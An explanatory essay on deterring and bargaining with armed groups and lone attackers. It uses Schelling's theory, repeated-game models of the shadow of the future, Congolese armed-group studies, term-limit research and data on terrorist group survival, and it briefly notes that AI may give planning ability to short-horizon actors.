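# Deterring and bargaining with non-state actors that cannot plan over time, and what this means for AI misuse

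## What do deterrence and bargaining require of the other side?

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making it look too harmful to them or too unlikely to succeed. Governments use it on one another, and police use it on burglars. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and scholars have argued over whether it can work against non-state actors, meaning people or organisations that are not governments. Here the term refers mainly to armed groups, criminal gangs and lone attackers. A government that cannot deter an attack has to stop it by force, pay the attacker not to carry it out, or accept the damage.

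Suppose the government of a neighbouring country and an armed group of forty people are each thinking of bombing a port city. The city's own government has announced that it will strike back at whoever does it. The neighbouring government has a capital, an army, trade that passes through that port, and ministers who expect to hold office next year. The group has some rifles, a few rented houses and leaders who may be dead by spring. The threat might therefore deter the neighbouring government but not the group. It is less obvious which of these differences would explain this, but the answer determines what, if anything, would restrain the group.

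### Punishment, denial, defence and compellence

Deterrence by punishment is the threat to harm something the actor values if it goes ahead with an unwanted act. *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), by the political scientist Reid Pauly, gives the everyday example of a library that fines late borrowers. The best-known military example comes from the Cold War, when Soviet conventional forces in Europe were much stronger than those of the Western alliance. The university lecture notes *Credible Commitments* explain that the Americans could therefore threaten to answer an invasion with everything they had, including nuclear weapons, and then wait.

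Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it look unlikely to succeed. A bicycle thief who sees a heavy lock moves on to another rack, and concrete barriers around an embassy may lead a bomber to give up. Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) argues that deterrence can work on many armed groups. It also counts a government's known refusal to make concessions as denial, since a bombing meant to change policy fails if the policy stays the same, even if the bomb goes off.

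Defence stops an attack, or limits the damage, once somebody tries. A safe protects money whether or not the burglar thought about it beforehand, and an interceptor brings down a missile whatever its owner believed. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that this kind of force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, because it needs no decision from the other side. Threats, however, depend on the other side's decision. A driver who bullies his way through a junction relies on the other driver to see him, value his own car and have control of it, so the tactic fails against a vehicle with nobody inside. Jail can be used as a defence or as a threat, and its success is measured by how many criminals it keeps off the streets in the first case and by how few people have to be jailed in the second.

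Compellence is Schelling's word for a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop something already under way. A landlord who turns off the water until the tenant leaves is compelling him. Another example is the American bombing of Libya in 1986, which, according to the military journal article *The Global War on Terrorism*, was partly meant to make Colonel Qaddafi stop sponsoring attacks on American targets in Europe.

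Compelling is usually harder than deterring. *The Art of Commitment*, by Schelling, explains that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, while a compellent threat needs a deadline, a first move by the side making it, and a clear statement of how much compliance will be enough. If compliance means months of good behaviour, the threat also needs a pledge, a hostage, or a way to restart the pressure. Many dealings with armed groups require compelling, since a government in the middle of a bombing campaign wants the group to change what it is doing. Such threats often fail even between states. Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method, and another in which the stronger side got what it demanded in 36 per cent of cases. A failed threat against an armed group therefore does not prove that the group lacks something governments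 have.

### The promise inside a threat

The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling calls this implicit promise the assurance. If the listener expects to be shot either way, the threat gives him no reason to stop. Pauly illustrates this with the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped for telling the truth, for lying and for keeping quiet, and so says what he likes. Similarly, in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's circle came to believe that no amount of compliance over weapons would end the sanctions on Iraq. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance.

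Steps that make a threat more believable, such as moving forces closer, can make the promise of restraint less believable. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. In Trager and Zagorcheva's nuclear example, extra weapons may seem to strengthen deterrence, but if they also make a first strike more tempting for their owner, the adversary has a reason to strike before the owner does.

A threat with an assurance attached is a kind of bargain. One side refrains from the act in exchange for not being punished, and both sides prefer this to a fight. According to Schelling, there is room for such a bargain only if hurting the opponent is worth little to us compared with what he can do for us, and if doing what we ask is less bad for him than the pain we can cause.

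### The conditions

Trager and Zagorcheva turn this reasoning into conditions that an adversary and a deterrer must jointly meet. The first two conditions apply to both punishment and denial, and the rest apply only to punishment.

1. The actor understands the threat, whether or not anyone has spelled it out.
2. Costs and benefits influence its decision enough to change it. This falls well short of perfect rationality.
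3. The deterrer can put at risk something that the actor values more than what it expects to gain by acting.
4. The actor believes both the threat and the promise. It will doubt the threat if carrying it out would leave the deterrer worse off, in the long run, than doing nothing. In a film that Schelling describes, a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, and his mate laughs, because a man with a cut throat cannot tell him.
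5. The preferences of the two sides overlap somewhere. If everything that pleases one hurts the other, no arrangement exists that both would choose over fighting.

Most of this fits into one comparison. In Trager and Zagorcheva's version, an attacker holds back when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of success multiplied by its probability. The assurance adds a term. Let B be the value of a successful attack to the attacker, p its chance of succeeding, C the harm threatened, q the chance of suffering that harm after an attack, and r the chance of suffering it anyway after doing nothing. The attack looks worthwhile when

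p × B > (q − r) × C

Some invented numbers show the effect of the last term. Suppose B is 100, p is 0.5, C is 200 and q is 0.4. A group that trusts the government to leave it alone if it behaves (r = 0) weighs an expected gain of 50 against an expected loss of 80, and does not attack. If the same group believes there is a 0.3 chance that the government will punish it even if it does not attack (r = 0.3), attacking raises its expected loss by only 20, from 60 to 80, so it attacks. The punishment for attacking is as severe and as likely as before, but the group no longer trusts that it will be spared if it holds back.

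### Why many people thought terrorists beyond deterrence

Trager and Zagorcheva found three arguments behind the view that none of this applies to terrorists. The first is that terrorists are irrational, so they don't weigh costs against benefits. The second is that they do weigh them, but want their goal so badly, and value their own lives so little, that no available punishment could outweigh it. In the terms above, this would make B enormous or C tiny. The third is that terrorists "lack a return address," as the political scientist Richard Betts put it, so there is no target for retaliation and q is close to zero.

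The American government adopted much of this view after 2001. In a speech at West Point on 1 June 2002, President George W. Bush said that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend" (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). That September, the White House repeated in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy, that traditional deterrence would not work against a terrorist enemy, because the enemy favoured wanton destruction, its soldiers sought martyrdom and it had no state. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy*, Bush (2006) told a later class of cadets that terrorists "cannot be deterred" because they had no borders to protect or capital to defend.

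Part of this disagreement is about what "deterrence" means. In the 2002 speech Bush described it as the promise of massive retaliation against nations, which can hardly apply to a group without a nation. In the 2006 speech he promised to accept nothing less than complete victory. That may have been the right policy towards al-Qaeda, but the threat came with no assurance that terrorists would gain anything by holding back. By Schelling's test this was an announcement of brute force, and ignoring it does not show that an enemy would ignore a conditional threat.

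The administration also did not act as if it believed its own strongest statements. In *Wrestling with Deterrence*, Knopf (2008) reviewed 22 of the administration's strategy documents on terrorism, rogue states, weapons proliferation and homeland security, and found that 21 named deterrence as part of American strategy. Vice President Dick Cheney complained in 2005 that weak responses to earlier attacks had taught terrorists that they could strike America without consequences. That complaint makes sense only if terrorists take consequences into account. In September 2006, less than four months after Bush's second West Point speech, the White House's *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism* announced a "new deterrence calculus" for terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. This approach combined the threat of an overwhelming response with efforts to limit the damage an attack could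 do and to advertise the government's ability to trace an attack to its source.

Of the three arguments, the charge of irrationality is the weakest, at least for organisations. Trager and Zagorcheva point to research showing that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve them, but they add that this need not hold for every individual who takes part, which leaves the question open for lone attackers. They regard motivation as the most serious difficulty, and their main reply is that a group willing to sacrifice lives may still fear for its cause. A group's lack of a known address matters less when the punishment targets its cause, since a powerful state can often damage the group's political prospects without finding its members.

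Alex Wilner's *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011) goes further, arguing that the attacks of 2001 reflected a failure to try deterrence. Osama bin Laden had watched Western forces leave Lebanon and Somalia after attacks, and had seen a weak response to the bombing of two American embassies in 1998. Al-Qaeda expected a limited reply. After the invasion of Afghanistan destroyed its sanctuary, one of its theoreticians, Abu al-Walid al-Masri, called bin Laden a "catastrophic leader" for misjudging American power. This is decent evidence that some people in al-Qaeda weighed consequences and had something to lose, but it cannot show that a clearer warning would have stopped the attacks.

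### Four meanings of "cannot plan over time"

The three arguments leave out time, a difference that the port example introduced. Retaliation normally comes after the attack, and the rewards of restraint come later still, so both depend on an actor who cares about later consequences. People often describe actors who may not care about them as unable to plan, but that description covers at least four conditions, and threats and offers work differently against each.

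A robber who needs money tonight may know that prison is likely next year and not care much about next year. He lacks patience, the weight an actor gives to future gains and losses compared with present ones. A gang leader may care a great deal about next year but doubt that he will live to see it. He has a low survival chance, the probability that an actor still exists in the next period to be rewarded or punished. The two men can behave identically, and theorists multiply patience and survival chance into a single discount factor, the present worth of next period's payoff. But a government might get the gang leader to think further ahead by making him safer, which would not make the robber more patient. A campaign to kill gang leaders shortens the gang leader's time horizon.

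Planning ability is a separate trait, the capacity to carry out a long series of steps towards a goal. A man who cannot follow a laboratory procedure or hold three accomplices together for a month may still fear prison, and an ordinary threat may be enough to stop him. His incompetence limits the harm he can do but does not make him harder to deter. Others can plan but would not be stopped by such a threat. Trager and Zagorcheva describe the years of recruiting, fundraising, visa applications and flying lessons behind the attacks of 11 September, by men who did not intend to survive them.

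The remaining condition is a leadership that cannot bind its members. Schelling quotes Shakespeare's Henry V, who turns weak control into a threat when he urges the town of Harfleur to surrender while his soldiers still obey him. But the same weakness hurts a leader who wants a settlement, because a government has little reason to make concessions for a ceasefire that his own men will break. This is one form of commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. Deterrence suffers as well, since a punishment that frightens the leader may not frighten the follower who holds the bomb. The government of a failed state cannot control its territory or enforce its decisions there, so it can have the same problem on a larger scale.

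Advanced AI can give planning ability to someone who has little of it, but it does not by itself make that person more patient, more likely to survive or better able to control followers. An actor who was once too incompetent to be very dangerous could therefore become capable of serious harm without gaining any of a government's reasons for restraint.

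## Why does a long future restrain governments, and when does it fail to?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union flew spy satellites over each other's territory and tacitly agreed not to attack them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, writes that each side might sustain such an arrangement by threatening to shoot down the other's satellites if its own were shot down. Destroying a satellite might have brought a short-term advantage, but both governments expected to keep needing satellites for years. Political scientists call this influence of later consequences the shadow of the future. A standard model in game theory gives a formula for how long the shadow must be to prevent an attack, based on what the attack would gain, what peace is worth and how often the victim can identify the attacker.

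### A model of restraint

In the prisoner's dilemma, two sides each choose whether to hold back or attack, without knowing the other's choice. A side gets T if it attacks while the other holds back, R if both hold back, and P, the mutual punishment, if both attack. T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a side that holds back while the other attacks gets the least. If the two meet only once, attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get P, although both would prefer R.

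If two governments expect to meet again, each can make its later behaviour depend on what the other does now. Suppose each plans to hold back until one of them traces an attack to the other, and then to fight forever. The threat is believable because, once fighting starts, neither side gains by stopping alone. Let q be the probability that the victim correctly attributes an attack. If the victim fails to do so, both sides carry on as before. Let δ be the discount factor (patience times survival chance), so that a payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes next period and δ² if it comes the period after.

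1. A side that always holds back gets R now, δR in the next period, δ²R in the one after, and so on. The whole stream is worth R/(1 − δ) today.
2. A side that attacks once gets T now. With probability q the victim traces the attack, and the attacker gets P in every later period, which is worth δP/(1 − δ) today. With probability 1 − q nothing changes, and the later periods are worth δR/(1 − δ).
3. Holding back is at least as good as attacking when

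   R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ)

4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

   (1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δq(R − P)

   The left side reflects the immediate gain from attacking, and the right side the later loss that the attacker risks.
5. Solving for δ gives the condition for restraint:

   δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P))

A side that plans to attack in every period until somebody catches it faces the same threshold, so checking a single attack is enough.

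If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the threshold is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, when victims trace every attack. It rises to 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8, when they trace one in four. A government with a patience of 0.95 and a survival chance of 0.99 has a discount factor of 0.94. An armed group with a patience of 0.9 and a survival chance of 0.7 has a discount factor of 0.63. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real government or group.

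| Case | Threshold | Government (0.94) | Armed group (0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, victims trace every attack | 0.50 | holds back | holds back |
| Same payoffs, victims trace one attack in four | 0.80 | holds back | attacks |
| Peace is no better than punishment (R = P) | 1.00 | attacks | attacks |
| T = 50, R = 3, P = 1, victims trace every attack | 0.96 | attacks | attacks |

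With the original payoffs, the government would hold back even if victims traced only one attack in fifteen, while the group would hold back only if it expected them to trace about six in ten. Better tracing therefore matters much more against the group. In the second case, more patience would not be enough to restrain the group, because even a perfectly patient group with a survival chance of 0.7 would have a discount factor of only 0.7. Its survival chance would have to rise to about 0.89.

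In the last two cases, the government does not hold back either. When R equals P, the actor has nothing to lose and the threshold is 1, which no actor with any doubt about the future can reach. A besieged movement whose members expect to be hunted whatever they do may be in this position. When T is 50, one successful attack is worth so much that years of peace barely compensate for giving it up. The government would need a patience of about 0.97 to hold back, and the group would attack however patient it was.

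The formula takes the assurance for granted. If r is again the chance of suffering the punishment without having attacked, this time in each period, the threshold becomes

(T − R)/((1 − r)(T − R) + (q − r)(R − P))

With the original payoffs and q at 0.25, an r of only 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, just above the government's 0.94. A victim that sometimes punishes the wrong party can therefore fail to restrain even a patient neighbour.

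q also depends on how the other possible attackers behave, not just on the victim's detective work. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who receives an unreliable clue about which of several attackers struck, and who wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it also becomes more suspect, and the others can attack with less fear of blame. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct after every cyberattack was to retaliate against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity. Better attribution technology will not always improve deterrence, according to slides on this research published by NSI (2019).

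### What the folk theorem promises

The general result behind this model is the folk theorem, which covers games that repeat without a known end. If the players are patient enough and can observe one another well enough, threats of later punishment can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each player more than the worst the others could force on them. Permanent peace between two governments is one such pattern.

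The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that it will happen. Two patient governments could also settle into a pattern where one raids the other every few months and the victim tolerates it because open war would be worse. Permanent fighting is stable in the model too, since neither side wants to be the only one to stop. Which pattern emerges depends on something outside the theorem, such as history, habit or negotiation.

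Restraint can also fail when both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish an attack in that round, so both sides attack. Holding back in the round before then protects nothing, so they attack in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fearon considers this unravelling fragile, because a small change, such as uncertainty about which round is the last, can prevent it. Among short-lived actors, a man who has decided to die in tomorrow's attack knows which round is his last, but a gang leader who thinks he will probably die this year still has some reason to prepare for surviving.

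### Bandits who stay and bandits who move on

The same reasoning applies to armed men deciding how much to take from people who cannot resist them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) contrasts roving bandits with stationary ones. Roving bandits compete to steal whatever they find, so people stop investing and producing, and soon there is little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps his rivals out can replace theft with taxes. He wants a share of next year's harvest, so he gains by leaving farmers their seed and keeping the peace. But a ruler who expects a short reign does better to seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before he loses power.

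Suppose a village's cattle are worth 100, and whoever controls the village can either seize them or collect 10 a year in taxes, starting now. At the government's discount factor from the example above, the taxes are worth about 168 today, so the government leaves the cattle alone. But at the group's discount factor, the taxes are worth about 27, so the group seizes the cattle.

Eastern Congo is a good place to look for this behaviour because the central government has lost direct control of large areas since the 1990s, and armed groups have often governed villages in its place. For *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020), ten surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 onwards. They spent a week in each village, interviewed households in private, and compared the answers with a history compiled by local specialists, including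 village elders. People may still have misremembered dates and events, but no government statistics could have replaced their accounts.

The study relied on two jumps in world mineral prices that Congolese armed groups did not cause. In 2000, after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, speculation drove the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, and by 2012 it was up to six times as high as before. Coltan is much easier to tax than gold because it is harder to hide. A miner may produce 50 kilograms of coltan in a day, which porters have to carry out in sacks, but he can hide a day's gold by swallowing it.

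When coltan rose in value, armed groups settled at the mines, set up customs posts on the roads out and provided protection. When gold rose in value, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, and sold permits to work. Sánchez de la Sierra combined taxation, protection and control into an index. Doubling the US price of coltan raised the index at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the index normally varies), and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. The takeovers were often violent. In 2000 the share of coltan municipalities that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 for gold municipalities.

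These results show that armed groups will invest in a kind of government when there is a steady income to tax, but they do not test Olson's claim about time. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, co-written with Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) point out that a richer mine also attracts rivals, who may shorten the bandit's stay. They instead studied a case in which an army suddenly ended a group's prospect of staying in the villages it ruled.

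The group was the FDLR, which grew out of the Rwandan soldiers and militias that carried out the 1994 genocide and had a reputation for extreme brutality. By 2009 it controlled almost all of a Congolese chiefdom called Basile. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, covers 18 villages under FDLR rule. The group ran some kind of court system in 94 per cent of them. It collected about $500 a year per village in poll tax, six times what it made from pillage. Then 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it into a nearby forest, but they could not protect the villages properly afterwards.

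The share of these villages that paid the FDLR taxes fell from 96 to 17 per cent. Their yearly chance of being pillaged by the FDLR rose by 23 percentage points relative to villages elsewhere, from a baseline of 9 per cent. The final version of the study found that the increase in attacks lasted four to five years and brought more kidnapping and rape. Henn and colleagues found no similar rise in attacks by other armed groups, or in FDLR attacks meant to punish villagers or reconquer territory. A former member of an armed group explained pillaging as Olson did: "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay."

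This is the best evidence available that losing a future can make an armed group more violent, although it comes from one group and one operation. The operation also cut off the FDLR's income, so its fighters might have looted out of hunger, regardless of what they expected of the following year. Either way, after the offensive succeeded, the group that had taxed the villagers began raiding them. An earlier peace treaty with other groups did not lead to a similar rise in violence, but Henn and colleagues report that it encouraged new groups to form.

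Rulers with a long future can still treat people badly. The economics blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that Olson assumes the settled bandit wants to maximise profit, which describes Stalin and Mao poorly. The Congolese data give this objection some support. On a welfare index, households scored 0.24 standard deviations higher under a local militia, and 0.32 higher under soldiers of the Congolese army, than with no armed group in control. Sánchez de la Sierra found no such gain under groups with outside loyalties, although they too had settled and collected taxes.

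### Leaders with short futures

The government in the model has a survival chance of 0.99, but the person who decides whether to attack may expect only a few more years in power. The United States has allowed its presidents only one re-election since 1951, and Mexico has allowed none since 1917. A president might have a patience of 0.95 and a 0.75 chance of still being in office next year, and care about nothing that happens after he leaves. His discount factor would then be 0.71, closer to the armed group's 0.63 than to his country's 0.94, and he would attack if victims could trace only one attack in four.

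Most leaders presumably care what happens to their country, party or reputation after they leave, so a shorter stay in office might not make them measurably more warlike. In *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017) adapt the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that the players are leaders, who enjoy being in office and feel only part of the harm a war does. Voters can discipline these leaders by threatening to remove them, but the threat does not work on a leader who cannot run again.

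The same researchers had earlier studied military conflicts among 177 countries since 1816. Two democracies whose leaders could both seek re-election were less likely to fight each other than two autocracies, or a democracy and an autocracy. This difference disappeared if at least one of the democratic leaders faced a binding term limit. Where the limit was two terms, conflict was more likely in the second term than in the first. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) similarly found that in 48 democracies with term limits, leaders in their final term were more likely to start a conflict than leaders who could still be re-elected.

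The pattern may have more than one cause. Carter and Nordstrom (2017), in *Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict*, consider a wider set of explanations, including leaders' own preferences. Some autocrats can expect decades in power, yet pairs of autocracies fight more often than pairs of democracies with re-electable leaders. In the model of Conconi and colleagues, the prospect of more time in office restrains a leader only if starting a war puts that time at risk. A failed war may hardly threaten the long future of an autocrat whom nobody can vote out.

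The study *The Politics of Diversion* found that leaders with short time horizons behaved more aggressively abroad, but only if they were in danger of losing office unconstitutionally, for instance in a coup. This is hard to reconcile with the research on term limits, because a president at the end of a final term leaves by constitutional means. The studies measure time horizons differently, and neither result should be treated as settled. Both suggest that a leader may not act with the long run in mind, even if the country is likely to last.

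Elections can also affect how long a war lasts. Fighting on might bring a victory that wins the leader the next election, but it also imposes costs that voters resent. Adam, Menuet and Sekeris (2024) concluded that when a war is costly to voters, the government is more likely to withdraw early if the election is far away. A leader facing an imminent vote has more reason to keep gambling on victory. The prospect of re-election might therefore discourage a leader from starting a war but also make him slower to end one already under way.

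### When patience makes agreement harder

Even leaders who look far ahead may hold out for a better deal. Fearon argues that earlier theorists of cooperation focused on whether governments would keep an agreement and neglected how they would choose one. In the first stage of his model, two states have to settle on one of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and the state that gives in first gets the one it likes less. In the second stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat until the other notices and responds.

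In the second stage, patience helps, as it does in the formula above. So do quick detection of cheating, small gains from it, and heavy losses from conflict. But in the first stage, patience encourages stubbornness. A state that expects to enjoy a deal for decades gains more from a better one and minds less about waiting another year to get it.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, measured against having no deal, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the model's least efficient outcome, they take a year on average to agree, and agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. By the same formula, leaders who discount the future by only 1 per cent a year would take ten years on average.

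The early Cold War looks like a case of this. Each superpower expected the other to be there for a long time, and both kept up the arms race even though they found it expensive. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. He accepted the expense of waiting because he expected the other side to give way first.

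Fear of cheating mattered too, since the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. The two sides began bargaining seriously in the early 1960s over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could monitor without sending inspectors. Spy satellites later made it possible to check compliance with missile limits. Fearon nevertheless judges that disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle, especially in the 1950s.

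That judgement rests on one short case study, and the theory behind it has limits that Fearon acknowledges. The model allows only two possible deals. In some models where the two sides can also choose a deal in between and know each other's interests, they agree at once, however patient they are. Fearon therefore predicts a long stalemate only in some cases. The historical record is also biased, because governments rarely bargain seriously over an agreement they expect the other side to break. A study of actual negotiations will therefore understate the problem of cheating. A government that never opens talks with an armed group may have concluded that no deal would hold.

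Both problems arise in civil wars. The factions expect a new constitution to govern them for many years, so each has a reason to keep fighting for better terms. Each also has reason to doubt that the others will keep to it, because a faction that gains control of the state may be able to destroy its rivals in a single betrayal. Those rivals would know who had attacked them but might have no means left to retaliate.

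## Do armed groups and lone attackers really lack a planning horizon?

The model of restraint used invented figures for an armed group's patience and chance of survival. Real groups don't take tests of patience, as some ordinary offenders have, so researchers have instead counted how long groups last, read their members' memoirs and internal letters, and compared what they demanded with what they got. This work only partly supports the premise that armed groups lack a planning horizon. About half of new groups collapse within a year, and many leaders struggle to control their followers. But groups that survive the first year often last for many more, and some have spent years preparing attacks.

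### What are they fighting for?

A group that attacks to win a state seeks a reward that may be decades away, and a government may be able to restrain it by threatening that reward. Someone who fights mainly for the company of other fighters gets that reward every day and may not care much what happens to the cause. Scholars disagree about which description fits better.

Kydd and Walter argue in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that groups attack civilians for political ends and often succeed. They describe an attack as a costly signal, an act that makes a claim believable because a bluffer would be unwilling to carry it out. If al-Qaeda had merely announced on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the warning would have had much less effect than the attacks did.

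Kydd and Walter describe five uses for such signals. A group can wear a government down, frighten its own population into obedience, provoke the government into brutality that wins the group support, wreck peace talks, or show that it is more committed than its rivals (outbidding). Provocation would be a strange choice for anyone who thought only about the present, because the retaliation comes before the new supporters do. Of the 42 groups that the US State Department listed as foreign terrorist organisations in 2005, Kydd and Walter judged that 31 wanted to replace a government and 19 wanted territory, with some wanting both.

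The evidence that terrorism succeeds comes largely from the political scientist Robert Pape, who studied suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003. He linked six of the eleven campaigns in his sample to significant policy changes by the target government. Max Abrahms disputed this finding in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). Ten of the eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey. Abrahms also thought Pape had mistaken tactical gains for victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 per cent during the period.

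Abrahms took 28 groups from the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations and checked whether they had achieved their 42 stated policy aims. They had achieved three (7 per cent). Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets had consistently failed, whatever their aims. Hezbollah had two of the three successes, both for driving foreign forces out of southern Lebanon.

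The two sides sometimes read the same event differently. Kydd and Walter cite the departure of American soldiers from Saudi Arabia, two years after the attacks of 11 September, as an example of terrorism working. Abrahms rates al-Qaeda's campaign to expel the United States from the Persian Gulf as a "limited success" and its other three aims as failures. He also leaves out intermediate gains such as publicity, though he agrees that terrorism often brings them. For example, the United Nations General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to speak eighteen months after Palestinian attackers killed eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics. A patient group would value such a gain, so excluding it may make terrorism look more pointless than it seemed to the people using it.

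A group's poor record does not prove that it has a short planning horizon, because it might look decades ahead and still be wrong. Abrahms says that his 2006 article is about whether terrorism gets results, not whether groups reason sensibly beforehand. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in a review for the *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (Forest, 2012), describes the 11 September attacks as a deliberate calculation that turned out to be mistaken.

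Two years later Abrahms argued that mistakes could not explain the whole pattern, because groups carry on for decades and ought to learn. *What Terrorists Really Want* (Abrahms, 2008) draws on the records of dozens of organisations since the late 1960s. It lists seven tendencies that he would not expect in people who were fighting mainly for political ends:

1. They do not achieve their political aims by attacking civilians.
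2. They turn to terrorism early, even where they could protest legally, and seldom give it up to become peaceful parties. Italian groups of the 1960s and early 1970s used it from the start of the protests.
3. They reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades said they wanted a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. When Israel offered Gaza and most of the West Bank in January 2001, they responded with a wave of attacks.
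4. Their political programmes keep changing. France's Action Directe moved between opposing Israel, nuclear energy and the Catholic Church.
5. They usually attack anonymously, so the target government cannot tell whose demands to meet. Three in four attacks after September 2001 went unclaimed.
6. They fight groups that have the same programme. In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers set about destroying other Tamil organisations instead of attacking the Sri Lankan government.
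7. They rarely disband, whether they have failed or their grievance has gone. When the Vietnam War ended, West Germany's Red Army Faction took up the Palestinian cause.

Abrahms's explanation is that people join these groups mainly to form close ties with other members. In interviews, 1,100 Turkish terrorists were ten times more likely to say they had joined because of friends than because of ideology. Among 516 detainees at Guantanamo Bay, knowing a member of al-Qaeda predicted turning to terrorism better than believing in jihad did. Even leaders could be vague about the cause. The founder of the Red Army Faction answered "That is not our concern" when asked what kind of society his group hoped to create.

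If Abrahms is right, refusing concessions will not discourage attacks, because the attackers are not seeking them. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists* (2008) that governments should weaken the social bonds between members, for instance by shortening the sentences of prisoners who inform.

Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) replied in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that they welcomed Abrahms's challenge but thought he had gone too far. They argued that a strategic account can explain all seven tendencies if it includes what happens inside a group, particularly between its leaders and their constituents. For instance, a leader might turn down a good offer to avoid losing the supporters he depends on.

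Competition between groups could also explain some of the tendencies. A group that destroys its rivals becomes the only one its community can support, which may be worth delaying the fight against the main enemy by a few years. Shapiro's review describes a study of Palestinian opinion in which secular groups that carried out attacks gained supporters from other secular groups, but not from the Islamists.

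This defence makes the strategic account harder to test. Almost any behaviour fits if a group can sensibly reject a compromise to keep supporters or accept one to gain territory. Choices that an impulsive group would be unlikely to make are better evidence. Shapiro's review cites research on Israel showing that Palestinian groups sent their more skilled operatives against harder targets. The supply of skilled volunteers also varied with the economy, as one would expect if people were less willing to take part when they had better alternatives.

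Both accounts may be partly right, because they describe different people. Kydd and Walter accept that a volunteer for a suicide mission may want revenge, money for his family or a place in paradise, but they think political aims usually drive the organisation that sends him. Most of Abrahms's evidence on friendship concerns why people join. It is weaker evidence about the leaders who decide when to attack, although a few of them could not explain what they were fighting for.

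A member who wants company can also care about the future. He presumably wants to have his comrades next year, and a threat to break up the group might worry him more than a threat to its cause. But restraint may break up the group too. Abrahms reports that attacks tend to bring in recruits and raise morale even when they achieve nothing politically. For such a group, as for a besieged movement, peace might be hardly better than punishment, and caring about the future would not restrain it.

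### How long do groups last?

In a 1992 encyclopedia article, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote of modern terrorist organisations, "Perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year." No one had yet compiled a worldwide data set of such groups. Dozens of later works repeated the figure, and one raised it to "well over 90 percent".

Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked the claim against the eight largest global data sets, which together cover 1968 to 2013. The share of groups that ended within their first year ranged from 25 to 74 per cent across the data sets, with an average of 52 per cent.

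Estimates of the failure rate vary widely because researchers disagree on what counts as a group. The three data sets with the lowest rates used records from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and contained about 600 groups each. The three with the highest rates used the Global Terrorism Database and contained more than 2,000 each. Short lists probably miss small groups that disappeared quickly, while long ones may count false names or cells of larger organisations as separate groups. Without the three short lists, the average failure rate rises to 68 per cent.

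Ideology makes some difference to how long groups survive. In Phillips's own data, 33 per cent of left-wing groups ended within a year, compared with 17 per cent of religious groups and 12 per cent of ethnic ones. The gaps were mostly smaller in the other data sets that recorded motives. *What explains the survival of terrorist groups?* (Phillips, 2016) reviewed ten quantitative studies and found that group size was among the factors repeatedly associated with longer survival.

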